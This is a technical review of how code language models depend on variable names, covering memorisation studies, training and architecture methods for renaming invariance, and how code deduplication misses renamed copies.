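The clearest way to separate recall from the difficulty of new names is to control what the model trains on. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) did this with TLA+, a language engineers use to describe how a system may behave. The researchers confirmed that each renamed description still worked by using a model checker, a program that explores the states a description allows.

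The researchers split 111 tasks in half and fine-tuned two copies of Google's Gemma 4 31B, each on a different half, so every task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. Each copy went through its training data three times. Both copies then wrote TLA+ from English instructions that used either the original names or random ones. The table shows the percentage of answers with the right behaviour on the 90 tasks where the researchers could check this automatically.

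| Names | Model trained on the task | Model not trained on it | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0% | 14.0% | 8.0 |
| Random | 17.1% | 12.7% | 4.4 |
| Cost of renaming | 4.9 | 1.3 | 3.6 |

The 1.3-point loss in the bottom row cannot come from forgotten answers, because that copy never trained on those tasks. Memorisation could explain only the further 3.6 points. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, trained in the same way, lost 4.9 points on unfamiliar tasks and a further 3.3 on familiar ones. With so few tasks, the true further loss could be zero in either model.

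A more sensitive measure is the probability the Qwen models gave to each token of the correct TLA+ text. Training on a task raised the average log probability by 0.34 with the original names but by only 0.18 with random ones. Some of that difference is inevitable, because a model cannot have memorised random names it never saw. But the gain also shrank, from 0.31 to about 0.24, for the keywords, operators and other text that renaming left unchanged. This is the most direct evidence that familiar names help a model recall the code around them, although about three quarters of the gain for that code remained without the original names.

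The study gives another reason not to treat a lower score after renaming as proof of memorisation. Under the benchmark's usual grading, renaming lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 28% to 18%. But the grader required certain exact names that the instructions often didn't mention. The model could sometimes guess an original name if it was conventional, such as `TypeOK`, but it couldn't guess a random replacement. When Bisharat and colleagues graded behaviour instead, the score fell only from 38.4% to 35.3%, which may be due to chance. They also tried meaningful new names, but could not establish whether these lowered the score less than random ones under this grading.

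### Familiar bugs and new ones

When a model's training data is unknown, researchers can make a rougher comparison between older and newer code. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had seven models fix bugs in original Java programs and in versions with names changed to synonyms and some syntax rewritten. On Defects4J, a long-standing public collection, the changes lowered success rates by 4 to 16 percentage points. On bugs from 2023, which the models were less likely to have memorised, the rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o rose slightly, while GPT-4o-mini's fell by 9 points.

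The comparison included only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in their original form. Some of those fixes were lucky, so the model would probably fix fewer of the rewritten versions even if rewriting had no effect. The same rule applied to the newer bugs, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between older and newer bugs, but only 15 to 37 newer bugs per model met it.

De Koning and colleagues also found that the performance of four open models dropped most on bugs from files whose text they predicted best. The models may have predicted these files well because they had memorised them, or because the code was simple. Renaming rarely did significant harm unless it was combined with changes to the syntax, although Gemma 2 27B was an exception. If these models were recalling fixes, they usually didn't need the exact names.

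Researchers can also test what a model can do without recall by using code too new to have been memorised. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) applies this test to source code reconstructed from machine code, which normally lacks the original names. Two models restored names better than chance even in functions written after the researchers had fixed their plan of analysis. On these new functions, the models' advantage over chance was 23% to 35% smaller than on textbook functions. The gap could be due to memorisation or to textbook functions being easier to recognise.

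### When memorised code comes back under other names

A model can recall memorised code without reproducing the original names. Meeus and colleagues studied functional memorisation, in which a model reproduces a training function's behaviour in different code. To separate recall from skill, they counted only functions that an earlier version of the model failed to reproduce.

In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities, which are hard to work out from a function's first line. The later model wrote differently structured code that gave the same results on 80% of the test inputs, while the earlier model's code matched on none. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 had memorised 1.0% to 3.4% of the functions in this way, with the highest rates in C and Rust. The 7-billion-parameter version had lower rates, at 0.7% to 2.8%.

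The comparison does not fully separate memorisation from skill, because the later model had also trained on other code, which may have improved its programming ability as well as adding to what it had memorised. Meeus and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing functions with distinctive logic and leaving out their descriptions.

The study also found that the kind of duplication was related to how the model reproduced a function. Python functions that the later model reproduced almost word for word had an average of 4.8 textual near-duplicates in the training data, compared with 0.2 for functions it did not reproduce. Functions whose behaviour it reproduced without closely matching their text had an average of 0.9 textual near-duplicates. They also had an average of 83 counterparts with similar meaning but different text, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce.

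This suggests that models may rely on the original names to recall code they saw as exact copies, but may still recall code they saw in varied copies after it is renamed. But the duplicate counts include functions that the earlier model could also write, and a function with 83 close variants is probably easier to write without memorising it. The prompts also kept each function's original name, so the study cannot show whether the model needed that name as a cue.

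### Varying copies and names together

No study in this report varies both the number of training copies and the names. Bisharat and colleagues came closest, but every familiar task appeared three times in training, always with its original names. The original names were also more natural than the random replacements, so the researchers had to measure separately how much renaming hurt performance.

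A better experiment would start with newly written functions and give each one two equally ordinary sets of names, A and B, that split into the same number of tokens. Some models would train on copies with names from A, and others on copies with names from B. The number of copies would range from none to a few hundred. Each copy would include an example input and its output, so a model could memorise the answer. Researchers would then test every model on both versions of each function.

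Write *c*(A, B) for the accuracy of models trained on A and tested on B. The advantage of familiar names is

*R*(*n*) = ½ [*c*(A, A) − *c*(A, B) + *c*(B, B) − *c*(B, A)]

If A is clearer and this adds 5 points to every model's accuracy on A, the first difference rises by 5 points and the second falls by 5, so *R*(*n*) stays the same. The effects of unfamiliar words, similar-looking names and extra tokens would cancel in the same way, provided they are equal for both groups of models. If repeated training makes recall depend on names, *R*(*n*) should grow with *n*, at least until the models can solve the functions without recall. Testing the models on new inputs would show whether they remember only the old answer or can also apply the function.

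Code that appears only once is also worth testing, because some of the passages that Borkar and colleagues found memorised after a single pass had no exact or near duplicates.

Another group of models would train on consistently renamed copies. No single name could then become a reliable cue, so these models' recall should drop less under new names than that of models trained on identical copies. The test should also ask for something the prompt does not contain, such as the missing body of the function. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of secret numbers in training text, when the surrounding text contained the number, models learned to copy it and showed no sign of having memorised it.

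## What makes a model less sensitive to names?

The simplest way to make a model less sensitive to names is to train it on copies of the same programs with many different variable names. Researchers have also changed the training objective, the input and the network. Most of these methods only make renaming less likely to change the model's answer, but a few guarantee that it never does.

### Training on renamed copies

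Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss *L*(θ; *x*, *y*) over programs *x* and their correct answers *y*. Augmentation renames each program at random before the model trains on it. Adversarial training uses the most harmful renaming instead. If E is the average over training examples, the two methods minimise

augmentation: E[ meanᵣ *L*(θ; *r*(*x*), *r*(*y*)) ]

adversarial training: E[ maxᵣ *L*(θ; *r*(*x*), *r*(*y*)) ]

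The adversarial version is called a min-max objective because a search finds the renaming *r* that maximizes the loss, and training then changes θ to lower it. Suppose a program has a loss of 0.1 under two sets of names and 1.6 under a third. The mean loss is 0.6, but adversarial training uses the maximum, 1.6, so it concentrates on the third set.

The difference matters when someone chooses names to cause mistakes. If a random renaming changes a model's answer 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 16 renamings per program will change the answer for 56% of programs.

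A drawback of adversarial training is that it requires searching for renamings that mislead the model. A program with three variables and 10,000 candidate names has about a trillion possible renamings, so software can find one that misleads the model but rarely the one that misleads it most. Each renaming it tries also requires another run of the model. A model that has learned to withstand renamings found by one search method may still fail on those found by a better one.

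Even random renaming can remove most of a model's dependence on names. Işık and Li trained small transformers to find truth values that make a logical formula true. For example, setting *a* to true makes "*a* or *b*" true. The letters work like variable names, since swapping them throughout the formula only swaps them in the answer. Işık and Li built one training set so that the letters always first appeared in the same order in the answers. An ordinary transformer trained on this set solved only 41.6% of the test formulas, compared with 95.6% when the training data had no such pattern. Randomly renaming the letters during training brought accuracy back to 93.9%.

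Augmentation also made the answers more consistent. For formulas with five letters, alpha-covariance rose from 0.11 to 0.93, where 1 means that renaming changes only the letters in the answer. Augmentation thus removed most of the dependence on names in Işık and Li's own experiment. They argue that only a different architecture can cure this dependence, which is true if a cure means removing it completely.

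Augmenting the data with random renaming can lower accuracy when training data is scarce. When the training set had 80,000 formulas instead of 800,000 and its variable names followed no habit, renaming raised alpha-covariance from 0.53 to 0.95 but lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 57.5%. On a related task in temporal logic, it raised accuracy by two points.

A further problem with real code is that its names contain information. In *Contrastive Code Representation Learning*, Jain, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer to name JavaScript methods. When they altered the labelled examples during training, the model's F1 score fell from 16.9 to 15.7 out of 100. The alterations combined renaming with three other changes, such as inserting code that does nothing, so renaming may not have caused the drop.

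### Pulling equivalent programs together

Jain and colleagues got better results by training the model on altered copies of code before it saw any labels. Their technique, ContraCode, starts with 1.8 million JavaScript methods. Software rewrites each one in up to 20 ways, for instance by renaming variables, removing dead code or compressing the syntax. A transformer with 23 million parameters then turns each version into a vector. Training moves the vectors for two versions of the same method closer together and those for different methods farther apart.

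Write *q* for the vector of one version, *k*⁺ for another version of the same method, and *k*⁻ for versions of other methods. The loss is

−log [ exp(*q*·*k*⁺/*t*) / (exp(*q*·*k*⁺/*t*) + Σ exp(*q*·*k*⁻/*t*)) ]

where the sum runs over the other methods, and *t* is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The fraction is a softmax, like the one in attention. It can be read as the probability of picking the right partner for *q* from a line-up, which in ContraCode contains more than 100,000 other methods.

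Suppose *q* is the vector for `f`, and *q*·*k*/*t* is 3 for the renamed copy of `f`, 1 for one unrelated function and 0 for another. The probability assigned to the renamed copy is then 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If renaming had lowered the copy's value from 3 to 1, the probability would be 0.42 and the loss 0.86. The unrelated functions are necessary because a model trained only to place copies close together could give every program the same vector.

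Jain and colleagues tested the vectors on 274 programs that people had written for 33 problems on the coding site HackerRank. The task was to recognise whether two programs solved the same problem. In a harder version, software generated 4 or 16 rewrites of one program in each pair and kept the one that misled the model most. The table gives AUROC out of 100, where random guessing scores 50.

| Pre-training | Original code | Worst of 4 rewrites | Worst of 16 rewrites |
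|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 22.7 | 3.1 |
| Predicting hidden tokens | 74.0 | 25.8 | 4.5 |
| ContraCode | 75.7 | 65.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 79.4 | 37.8 | 10.1 |

Scores can fall below 50 because the rewrite is chosen to make the model being tested fail. ContraCode was far more robust than the other models, although its score still fell when more rewrites were tried. Combining both kinds of pre-training gave the best results on original code but lost most of ContraCode's robustness. One likely reason is that predicting hidden tokens rewards a model for learning which names people use.

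The paper's headline gain of 39 points (65.0 versus 25.8) doesn't measure sensitivity to names alone, since the rewrites could also change syntax. Renaming may not have been the most useful part of the training. When Jain and colleagues left it out, accuracy at inferring variables' types fell by 0.7 points, compared with 2.0 when they left out the changes that compress code.

These results are mainly of historical interest because they come from models thousands of times smaller than today's large ones, but the method's limitation is more lasting. The loss falls as the vectors for two versions of a program move closer together, but minimizing it doesn't guarantee that the vectors become identical, and a small gap can still put them on opposite sides of a classifier's cut-off.

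### Adding a graph of the program

A more recent approach gives the model a description of the program's structure alongside its text. *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2025) begins with an example of how a model can fail without this description. Qwen2.5-Coder correctly summarised a function that calculates a final price, but after the variable `price` was renamed `efg`, it described the function as retrieving a random parameter.

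The CGBridge method turns each program into a graph. The nodes are pieces of syntax, and the edges record how the pieces nest, which statement can run after which, and where each value goes. In `f`, one edge would link the line that sets `total` to zero with the line that adds to it. A separate network, pre-trained on about 270,000 such graphs, converts the graph into a vector. A second network, the bridge, turns that vector into 32 extra vectors that go before the prompt. The language model stays frozen, so training changes only the bridge.

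Chen and colleagues then replaced the names of functions and internal variables with random ones and had a language model grade the summaries from 0 to 4. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B.

| Version of the model | Original names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 2.78 | 2.71 | −2.5% |
| Fine-tuned on text with LoRA | 2.83 | 2.40 | −15.2% |
| Given the graph as text | 2.96 | 2.13 | −28.4% |
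| CGBridge | 3.23 | 3.22 | −0.3% |

When names were randomized, the LoRA version lost 15.2%, the model without fine-tuning lost 2.5%, and CGBridge lost 0.3%. Most of the LoRA version's sensitivity therefore came from fine-tuning on summaries, which seems to have taught the model to rely on names. CGBridge was also trained on summaries, but its language model was frozen, so part of its advantage may come from the freezing rather than the graph. Training the same kind of bridge without a graph would separate the two effects. Structural information doesn't help in every form, since the model did worst with random names when the graph was written out in its prompt (third row).

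The grades need some caution too, because the grader scored fluency and coherence as well as relevance and consistency, and a wrong summary can be fluent. Chen and colleagues also kept the names of external library functions, which can reveal a lot about what a program does.

CGBridge does not guarantee renaming invariance. The prompt still contains the code with its names, and the graph contains them too, because each identifier node includes the identifier's text.

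### Replacing names with placeholders

Removing the names from the input gives a stronger guarantee. If software replaces the variables with placeholders numbered by first appearance, `nums`, `total` and `n` become `var1`, `var2` and `var3` in all four versions of `f`. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input must then give the same answer for all four. If that answer contains a placeholder, the software changes it back to the original name.

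This works only if the model has trained on placeholders. In Lam and colleagues' tests, a model trained on ordinary code became worse at output prediction when the names in its input were replaced with neutral ones.

In *Empirical Study of Transformers for Source Code*, an early study of what transformers can learn without names, Chirkova and Troshin (2021) trained separate models on real names and on placeholders. They removed duplicates and kept each GitHub user's code in a single split. The tasks were to find where the wrong variable had been used and point to the right one, to complete code, and to name functions. All scores in the table are out of 100, but each task has its own measure.

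| Task | Language | Real names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a wrong variable | Python | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| Fixing a wrong variable | JavaScript | 75.6 | 78.5 |
| Completing code | Python | 54.6 | 58.8 |
| Completing code | JavaScript | 64.2 | 60.8 |
| Naming functions | Python | 35.7 | 25.3 |
| Naming functions | JavaScript | 24.6 | 13.7 |

The placeholder models did at least as well at fixing wrong variables, but they scored 10 to 11 points lower at naming functions. In one example, a function counts how often each word occurs and stores the counts in a dictionary. With real names, the model predicted "get dict", which is close to the programmer's "get dictionary", but with placeholders it predicted "get all".

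The gains from placeholders probably wouldn't carry over to current models. Chirkova and Troshin's models treated each name as one token and had a limited vocabulary, so about a quarter of the names and other values were replaced by the same "unknown" token. Placeholders kept these values distinct. Subword tokenisers solve the same problem without discarding the names.

Chirkova and Troshin also tested whether the models used placeholders to tell which positions held the same variable. When they removed that information, accuracy at fixing wrong variables in Python fell from 81.7% to 32.4%, but the score for naming functions stayed at 25.3. The model predicted a function's name mostly from the kinds of syntax in it, without tracking variables through the code. Placeholders can therefore stop a model from relying on names without making it use the structure that remains.

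Placeholders also have an order, which variables in a program do not. If someone adds an unused parameter before `nums`, `var1`, `var2` and `var3` become `var2`, `var3` and `var4`, and an ordinary transformer has a different embedding for each. A model trained on programs with at most ten variables has no trained embedding for `var11`. Chirkova and Troshin drew placeholders at random from a list of 1,000 to avoid a fixed order. This removes the guarantee, because two copies of one program can receive different placeholders.

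### Embeddings without fixed names

Some researchers have changed the network so that variables have no order and no permanent embeddings. Renamer, a 2023 design by Ankner and colleagues, is built so that renaming variables doesn't change its output. On a task that involves simulating a computer's processor, it made 25% to 53% fewer errors than an ordinary transformer. That is a good result, but names carry no information in that task, and Renamer was not designed to handle more variables than its training data contained.

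Işık and colleagues designed embeddings for that purpose. Each variable's vector has a learned part and a random part. The learned part is the same for all variables and marks the token as a variable, while the random part distinguishes it from other variables. Attention can match a variable's occurrences by comparing these vectors. A new variable needs only a new random part.

The randomness also rules out a guarantee, because the same program can get a different answer with a different random draw. The later paper by Işık and Li therefore removes randomness as well as names.

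### One stream for each variable

Işık and Li's Symbol-Invariant Transformer processes several versions of the input in parallel, one for each variable. In the version for `total`, every occurrence of `total` gets one learned vector, here called THIS, and every other variable gets another, called OTHER. Işık and Li call these versions streams. They tested the design on logic and on copying strings, not on code, but a line of `f` illustrates it well:

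| Stream | Input for `if n % 2 == 0: total += n` |
|---|---|
| `nums` | `if OTHER % 2 == 0: OTHER += OTHER` |
| `total` | `if OTHER % 2 == 0: THIS += OTHER` |
| `n` | `if THIS % 2 == 0: OTHER += THIS` |

The network never sees the variable names. Each stream goes through ordinary attention separately, and all streams share the same parameters, so adding a variable adds a stream but no new parameters.

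A single stream isn't enough, because the one for `total` can't tell `nums` from `n`. The network therefore combines the streams in an aggregation step. Write **h**ᵢⱼ for the vector at position *j* in stream *i*. The combined vector at position *j* is

**g**ⱼ = **h**ᵢⱼ if position *j* holds variable *i*

**g**ⱼ = the average of **h**ᵢⱼ over all streams, if position *j* holds no variable

Suppose the vectors are single numbers. If the three streams have 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 at `+=`, the combined value is their average, 0.5. If they have 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3 at `total`, the combined value is the `total` stream's value, 0.9. Every stream then attends to this combined sequence, in which each variable's value comes from its own stream, so the `total` stream can use what the network has computed about `n`.

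At the output, the model scores an ordinary token such as `return` by averaging that token's scores across the streams. A variable's score is the score for THIS in its own stream. If the next token should be a variable, and THIS scores 0.5 in the stream for `nums`, 3.0 in the stream for `total` and 1.0 in the stream for `n`, the model writes `total`.

### Why renaming cannot change the answer

Işık and Li prove that the model is invariant to every swap of variable names, for every input. They do this by tracing a renaming through the network.

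If `total` becomes `maximum`, the stream for `maximum` has the same input that the stream for `total` had, with THIS and OTHER in the same places. Renaming several variables at once can change the order of the streams but not their contents. The order doesn't affect attention within a stream, since all streams share the same parameters. It doesn't affect the average either, since a sum is the same in any order. The positions where the network keeps one stream's own vector also stay the same, because the variable still occurs in the same places. Each layer therefore passes on the same streams as before, possibly in a new order. At the output, the score of 3.0 that belonged to `total` now belongs to `maximum`.

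The argument holds for any parameters, so it doesn't depend on the training data. The only exception is rounding, because a computer can get a slightly different sum when it adds numbers in another order.

Experiments confirm that the network's alpha-covariance is exactly 1. But a model can score low and still be perfectly accurate. For example, swapping the names in "*a* or *b*" gives "*b* or *a*", and a model that sets *a* to true is right for both. Undoing the swap turns its second answer into "*b* is true", so the two versions have different answers and the alpha-covariance is 1 − 1/1 = 0.

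This explains how GPT-5.2 could solve 99.7% of the propositional formulas yet have an alpha-covariance of only 0.01 on formulas with five letters. Five letters can be rearranged in 120 ways, and a score that low means nearly every rearrangement produced a different answer. GPT-5.2's choice among possible answers therefore depended heavily on the letters. Işık and Li turned off the model's reasoning for this measurement to save money and did not check whether the answers were correct, so the score is not evidence that the model made mistakes.

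### Results on logic

The table compares the accuracy of four methods on Işık and Li's two logic tasks. On their third task, copying strings, neither the invariant network nor the methods they compared it with made any errors. Temporal logic adds statements about time, such as "*a* holds until *b* does". "Naming habit" means that in the training answers, the letters always first appeared in the same order, and "less data" means a tenth of the usual training set.

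| Method | Propositional, naming habit | Propositional, less data | Temporal, naming habit | Temporal, less data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 41.6% | 63.3% | 34.1% | 87.5% |
| Random renaming | 93.9% | 57.5% | 98.0% | 89.5% |
| Random embeddings | 93.3% | 55.2% | 95.9% | 87.3% |
| Symbol-Invariant Transformer | 98.0% | 70.4% | 98.2% | 93.5% |

The invariant network did best in every column. Its advantage over random renaming was largest when data was scarce, which makes sense because the network doesn't have to learn from examples that letters are interchangeable. Random embeddings were slightly less accurate than random renaming throughout, so their main benefit is handling new symbols.

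The invariant network can also handle more letters than it saw in training. After training on formulas with at most five letters, it solved 97.6% of propositional formulas with ten, while an ordinary transformer trained on ten letters solved 87.9%. Without the aggregation step, the network's accuracy on a test set with up to ten letters and longer formulas fell from 95.1% to 72.4%. In temporal logic, all the methods performed about equally well with extra letters, probably because the difficulty lies more in the timing than in how the letters relate.

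### What the logic results leave open for code

The largest of these logic tests had ten symbols, while a real program can have hundreds of variables. Computation grows in proportion to the number of streams. Going from five letters to ten roughly doubled memory use, from 1.9 to 3.9 gigabytes, for a network with fewer than three million parameters. Işık and Li suggest dropping some streams to reduce computation. The choice of which to drop would have to depend on where a variable occurs and not on its name, or the guarantee would fail.

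The network also can't introduce new variables, because it has streams only for variables in the input. It could predict the output of `f` but not write `f` from an English description. Spare streams might solve this, though Işık and Li have not tested them.

Code also mixes names that a model can ignore with names that it needs. Every letter in logic is interchangeable, and so is a Python variable name like `total`, but `sum` usually refers to a built-in function, and a library function's name determines what the program does. Software would have to separate the two kinds of name correctly before the model saw the program. If the software treated a library function as a variable, the model would give consistent answers about the wrong program.

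Converting an existing transformer may take less compute than training a large invariant model from scratch. Işık and Li converted an ordinary transformer by using one letter's embedding as THIS and another's as OTHER, then fine-tuned it. After five passes through the data, it scored 71.4% on the larger propositional test set, close to the 72.4% of an invariant network trained from scratch. Neither had the aggregation step, so both scored far below the full design. No one has tried the conversion on a large code model.

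### The price of ignoring names

A fully invariant model can't use an informative name, because its output must stay the same when variables are renamed. If it describes `hours` times `wages` as someone's pay, it must give the same description for `var1` times `var2`. Better training won't remove this limit where names are legitimate evidence.

Combining two models can recover some of what is lost when placeholders replace names. Chirkova and Troshin averaged the predictions of a model trained on real names and one trained on placeholders. For wrong variables in Python, the pair scored 86.7%, compared with 82.8% for two models that both used real names. Code completion also improved, from 56.4 to 61.8. But at naming functions, the mixed pair scored only 32.2, compared with 35.6 for the two models with real names. An equal average gives names too little weight in tasks where they are the best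 evidence, and someone has to identify those tasks beforehand. The average also changes when variables are renamed, because one of the two models still depends on names.

With a closed commercial model, a user can get closer to invariance by voting. The user gives the model several randomly renamed copies of a program, undoes the renaming in each answer, and takes the most common one. If the copies covered every possible renaming and the model always gave the same answer to the same input, the vote would be exactly invariant apart from ties, because renaming the program would only change the order of the copies. A few copies give an approximation, and each requires another run. Voting can also make a model consistently wrong if it does well with the original names and badly with most others. Unlike an invariant network, though, voting lets the user rename variables for output prediction and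 keep the original names for a summary.

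## What does deduplication remove, and what does it miss?

Code deduplication usually takes two passes, one to remove exact duplicates and one to remove near-duplicates. Both compare text, including variable names, so they can miss a copy whose variables have been consistently renamed.

### Identical files

Deduplication software first computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that is always the same for identical text and almost certainly different for any other. Comparing hashes is fast and removes many files. Kocetkov and colleagues found that only 5.28 billion of the 51.76 billion files in the GitHub projects they downloaded for The Stack were distinct. *OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly 75% of the files collected to train a code model were exact duplicates.

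A hash doesn't show how much two files differ. Adding a comment to `f` or renaming `total` changes the hash as completely as rewriting the function would. *Code2Doc* (2025), a dataset of documented functions, strips comments and extra spacing before comparing functions, which catches Type-1 clones but not clones with renamed variables.

### Comparing names and literals

To find near-duplicates, Allamanis compared the identifiers and literals in each pair of files. His tool measures their overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items two collections share by the number that occur in either:

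*J*(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The tool computes the similarity between two files twice. The first time, each name or literal counts once, so `f` has the six items `f`, `nums`, `total`, `n`, `0` and `2`. The second time, repeats count too, so `total` contributes three items. Two files are duplicates if the first similarity is above 0.8 and the second above 0.7. The tool skips files with fewer than 20 identifier tokens.

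Suppose two files share ten identifiers and have no literals, and someone renames three of the identifiers in one copy. The files now share seven names out of 13, so their similarity is 7/13, or 0.54, and deduplication keeps both. In general, if someone renames *k* of *m* names, the similarity falls to (*m* − *k*)/(*m* + *k*), which is below 0.8 when more than a ninth of the names have changed.

Allamanis examined 200 of the pairs his tool had found, and all of them were real duplicates. That check can't reveal the copies the tool missed, so a test set cleaned this way may still contain copies of training files with renamed variables. These copies wouldn't help a model guess the original variable names, but they could help it with the rest of the code.

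### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

Allamanis's tool compared every file with every other, which took five hours for 112,000 JavaScript files. A collection a hundred times as large would need about 10,000 times as many comparisons. Large training sets therefore use a shortcut called MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing, which Son, Kim and Lee (2025), in *SEDD*, describe in detail:

1. Split each file into short overlapping runs of words, for example runs of five, called 5-grams.
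2. Use a hash function to turn every 5-gram into a number, and keep only the smallest. Repeat this with, say, 256 different hash functions. The 256 smallest numbers form the file's signature.
3. Cut the signature into bands, for example 32 bands of 8 numbers. The numbers in a band are called its rows.
4. Compare two files only if all the numbers in at least one band agree.
5. For those pairs, estimate the similarity as the share of the whole signature that agrees. Group the files that exceed a threshold, and keep one file from each group.

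Step 2 works because each distinct 5-gram in the two files is equally likely to have the smallest number. Apart from rare collisions, the two files have the same smallest number exactly when the 5-gram with the smallest number overall is in both files. The probability of this is their Jaccard similarity, *s*.

All *r* rows of a band therefore agree with probability *s*ʳ. With *b* bands, the probability that at least one band agrees, so that the files are compared, is

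1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ

With 32 bands of 8 rows, the probability that locality-sensitive hashing selects a pair for comparison is about 0.12 at a similarity of 0.5, 0.85 at 0.7, and almost 1 at 0.9. The method therefore skips most dissimilar pairs while still comparing most similar ones.

The shortcut misses few near-duplicates. In a test on a million news articles, Son and colleagues found 289,229 near-duplicates by comparing all the signatures in full, and their faster version found 281,355 of these, or about 97%. For code, the choice of what to compare matters more than the shortcut.

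### How one new name changes the comparison

Excluding punctuation, `f` has 17 words, 11 of them distinct. If `total` is renamed to `var1`, the two versions share 10 of the 12 distinct words that appear across both, a similarity of 0.83.

With 5-grams, the same change lowers the similarity far more. The function has 13 of them, and `total` occurs in eight. The two versions share only the other five, so their similarity is 5/(5 + 8 + 8), or 0.24. With 32 bands of 8 rows, the software has about a 0.03% chance of comparing the two versions.

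Renaming a variable lowers the similarity less in longer files. If a file has 1,000 words and no repeated 5-grams, renaming one variable that occurs ten times in widely separated places changes 50 of the 996 5-grams, and the similarity is still 0.90. Someone would have to rename about 3.5% of the words to push it below 0.7. That isn't many for a person who is adapting the code to a new purpose. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) says that renaming commonly happens during such adaptation.

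Comparing words in order would give a higher similarity score, because renaming changes only three of the 17 words in `f` and 82% still match. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) uses a check of this kind, with a cut-off of 0.8, but only to confirm pairs that MinHash has already matched, which would not include the renamed `f`.

### How many renamed copies remain?

To count the renamed copies that remain after deduplication, one could take a training set that has already been through both passes, replace the variable names with numbered placeholders, and look for matching functions. The placeholders would make all four versions of `f` identical. Most of the matches would be renamed copies, and any others would differ only in spacing or comments. Published counts of near-duplicates can't be used instead, because the tools that produce them miss renamed copies.

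Tools that ignore names already exist. *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection* (2025) notes that some clone detectors find Type-1 and Type-2 clones effectively but do worse once statements have changed. *ComPile* (2023), a dataset of compiled programs, uses a hash of each program's structure. The hash ignores changes that don't affect meaning, except changes to the names of called functions. It also leaves out some details that do affect meaning, so it can match near-duplicates. The method only works on code that compiles, which rules out many of the loose files on GitHub.

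Renamed copies should be removed from a test set because they can inflate a model's score. Nobody has shown that removing them from training data would help, and there they might teach a model that names are interchangeable.

### Practice in four training sets

Developers of large code models use the same general method but different settings. They deduplicated The Stack and the data for two later models, StarCoder2 and OpenCoder, file by file. For DeepSeek-Coder, they instead compared whole repositories, the folders in which GitHub stores projects. The table draws on Kocetkov and colleagues, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), and Huang and colleagues.

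| Training data | Unit compared | Split into | Similarity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | File | Single words | 0.85 |
| StarCoder2 | File | 5-grams | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Repository | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenCoder | File | 5-grams | About 0.98 |

Other developers have chosen similar values. *Granite Code Models* (2024) uses 0.7, and Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *aiXcoder-7B*, use 0.85.

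The figure for OpenCoder follows from Huang and colleagues' use of 16 bands of 128 rows, because all 128 numbers in a band rarely agree unless two files are almost the same. The formula gives a 2% chance of a match at a similarity of 0.95, and a 71% chance at 0.98. OpenCoder's settings would almost always keep the 1,000-word file with one renamed variable, which has a similarity of 0.90, whereas StarCoder2's would normally remove it. This may be one reason why OpenCoder's second pass removed only 6% of the data, while The Stack's removed 38.6% of the permissively licensed files.

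Neither of the other two file-level settings is better in every case. The renamed `f` scores 0.83 under The Stack's settings, just below the threshold of 0.85, and 0.24 under StarCoder2's, far below the threshold of 0.7. But StarCoder2's settings remove more files overall. Chopra cites an earlier project, SantaCoder, in which switching to these settings removed a further 16% to 20%.

Guo and colleagues compared whole repositories because their model trained on each project's files in order of dependency, and removing single files can leave gaps. However, this method can miss copied libraries. Suppose two projects each consist of 100 files of their own and the same 100 library files, all of equal length. Their similarity is only 100/300, or 0.33, so both projects stay in the dataset, each with its copy of the library.

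Huang and colleagues compared deduplication by repository with deduplication by file on 485 million Python files. Deduplicating by repository kept 99 billion tokens, about three times as many as deduplicating by file, but 52 billion of those tokens were in files identical to another file. A model with 1.5 billion parameters also did better on HumanEval and MBPP when trained on the data deduplicated by file. StarCoder2's developers tried to limit the gaps differently, by preferring the copy from the repository with the most stars and forks, which are signs of popularity.

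### Every version of every file

These training sets were mostly built from one version of each project. Newer ones often include the project's history, so that models can learn how programmers change code. Chopra's November 2026 study measured how deduplication affects such data, using a random sample of 306 active public projects and 25 mature ones with long histories.

Removing exact duplicates removes none of the 19 copies of the current code in a typical history, and none of the 89 in a mature one. Chopra then ran a near-deduplication script on every version of every file. BigCode, the collaboration behind The Stack and StarCoder2, released the script.

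| Similarity needed | Copies left, typical project | Copies left, mature project |
|---|---|---|
| No second pass | 19 | 89 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 0.85 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The script ran on only ten of the mature projects because some of the largest histories would have taken too long. The script removes so much because most edits are small. In the typical project, only 8.7% of the text in a changed file is new, and most of the rest was already in the previous version of the same file.

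Deduplication often keeps an old version of a file, because the script keeps whichever member of a duplicate group comes first in its input, regardless of date. When the input order was effectively random, the script kept the current version of only 52% of files in typical projects and 40% in mature ones. Keeping the newest member instead raised both figures to 94%, and the data grew by only 0.1 to 0.2 copies of the current code.

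An old version of a file lacks later corrections. Chopra cites *Cracks in The Stack* (2025), in which Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 17% of the files in The Stack v2, the dataset behind StarCoder2, had a newer version in their project. About one in six of those newer versions fixed a bug. Chopra didn't train any models, so the case for keeping the newest version rests on this kind of reasoning, not on a measured improvement. That reasoning also doesn't apply to training data made up of edits, where the model should learn from the successive versions.

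### Why benchmark answers need a separate step

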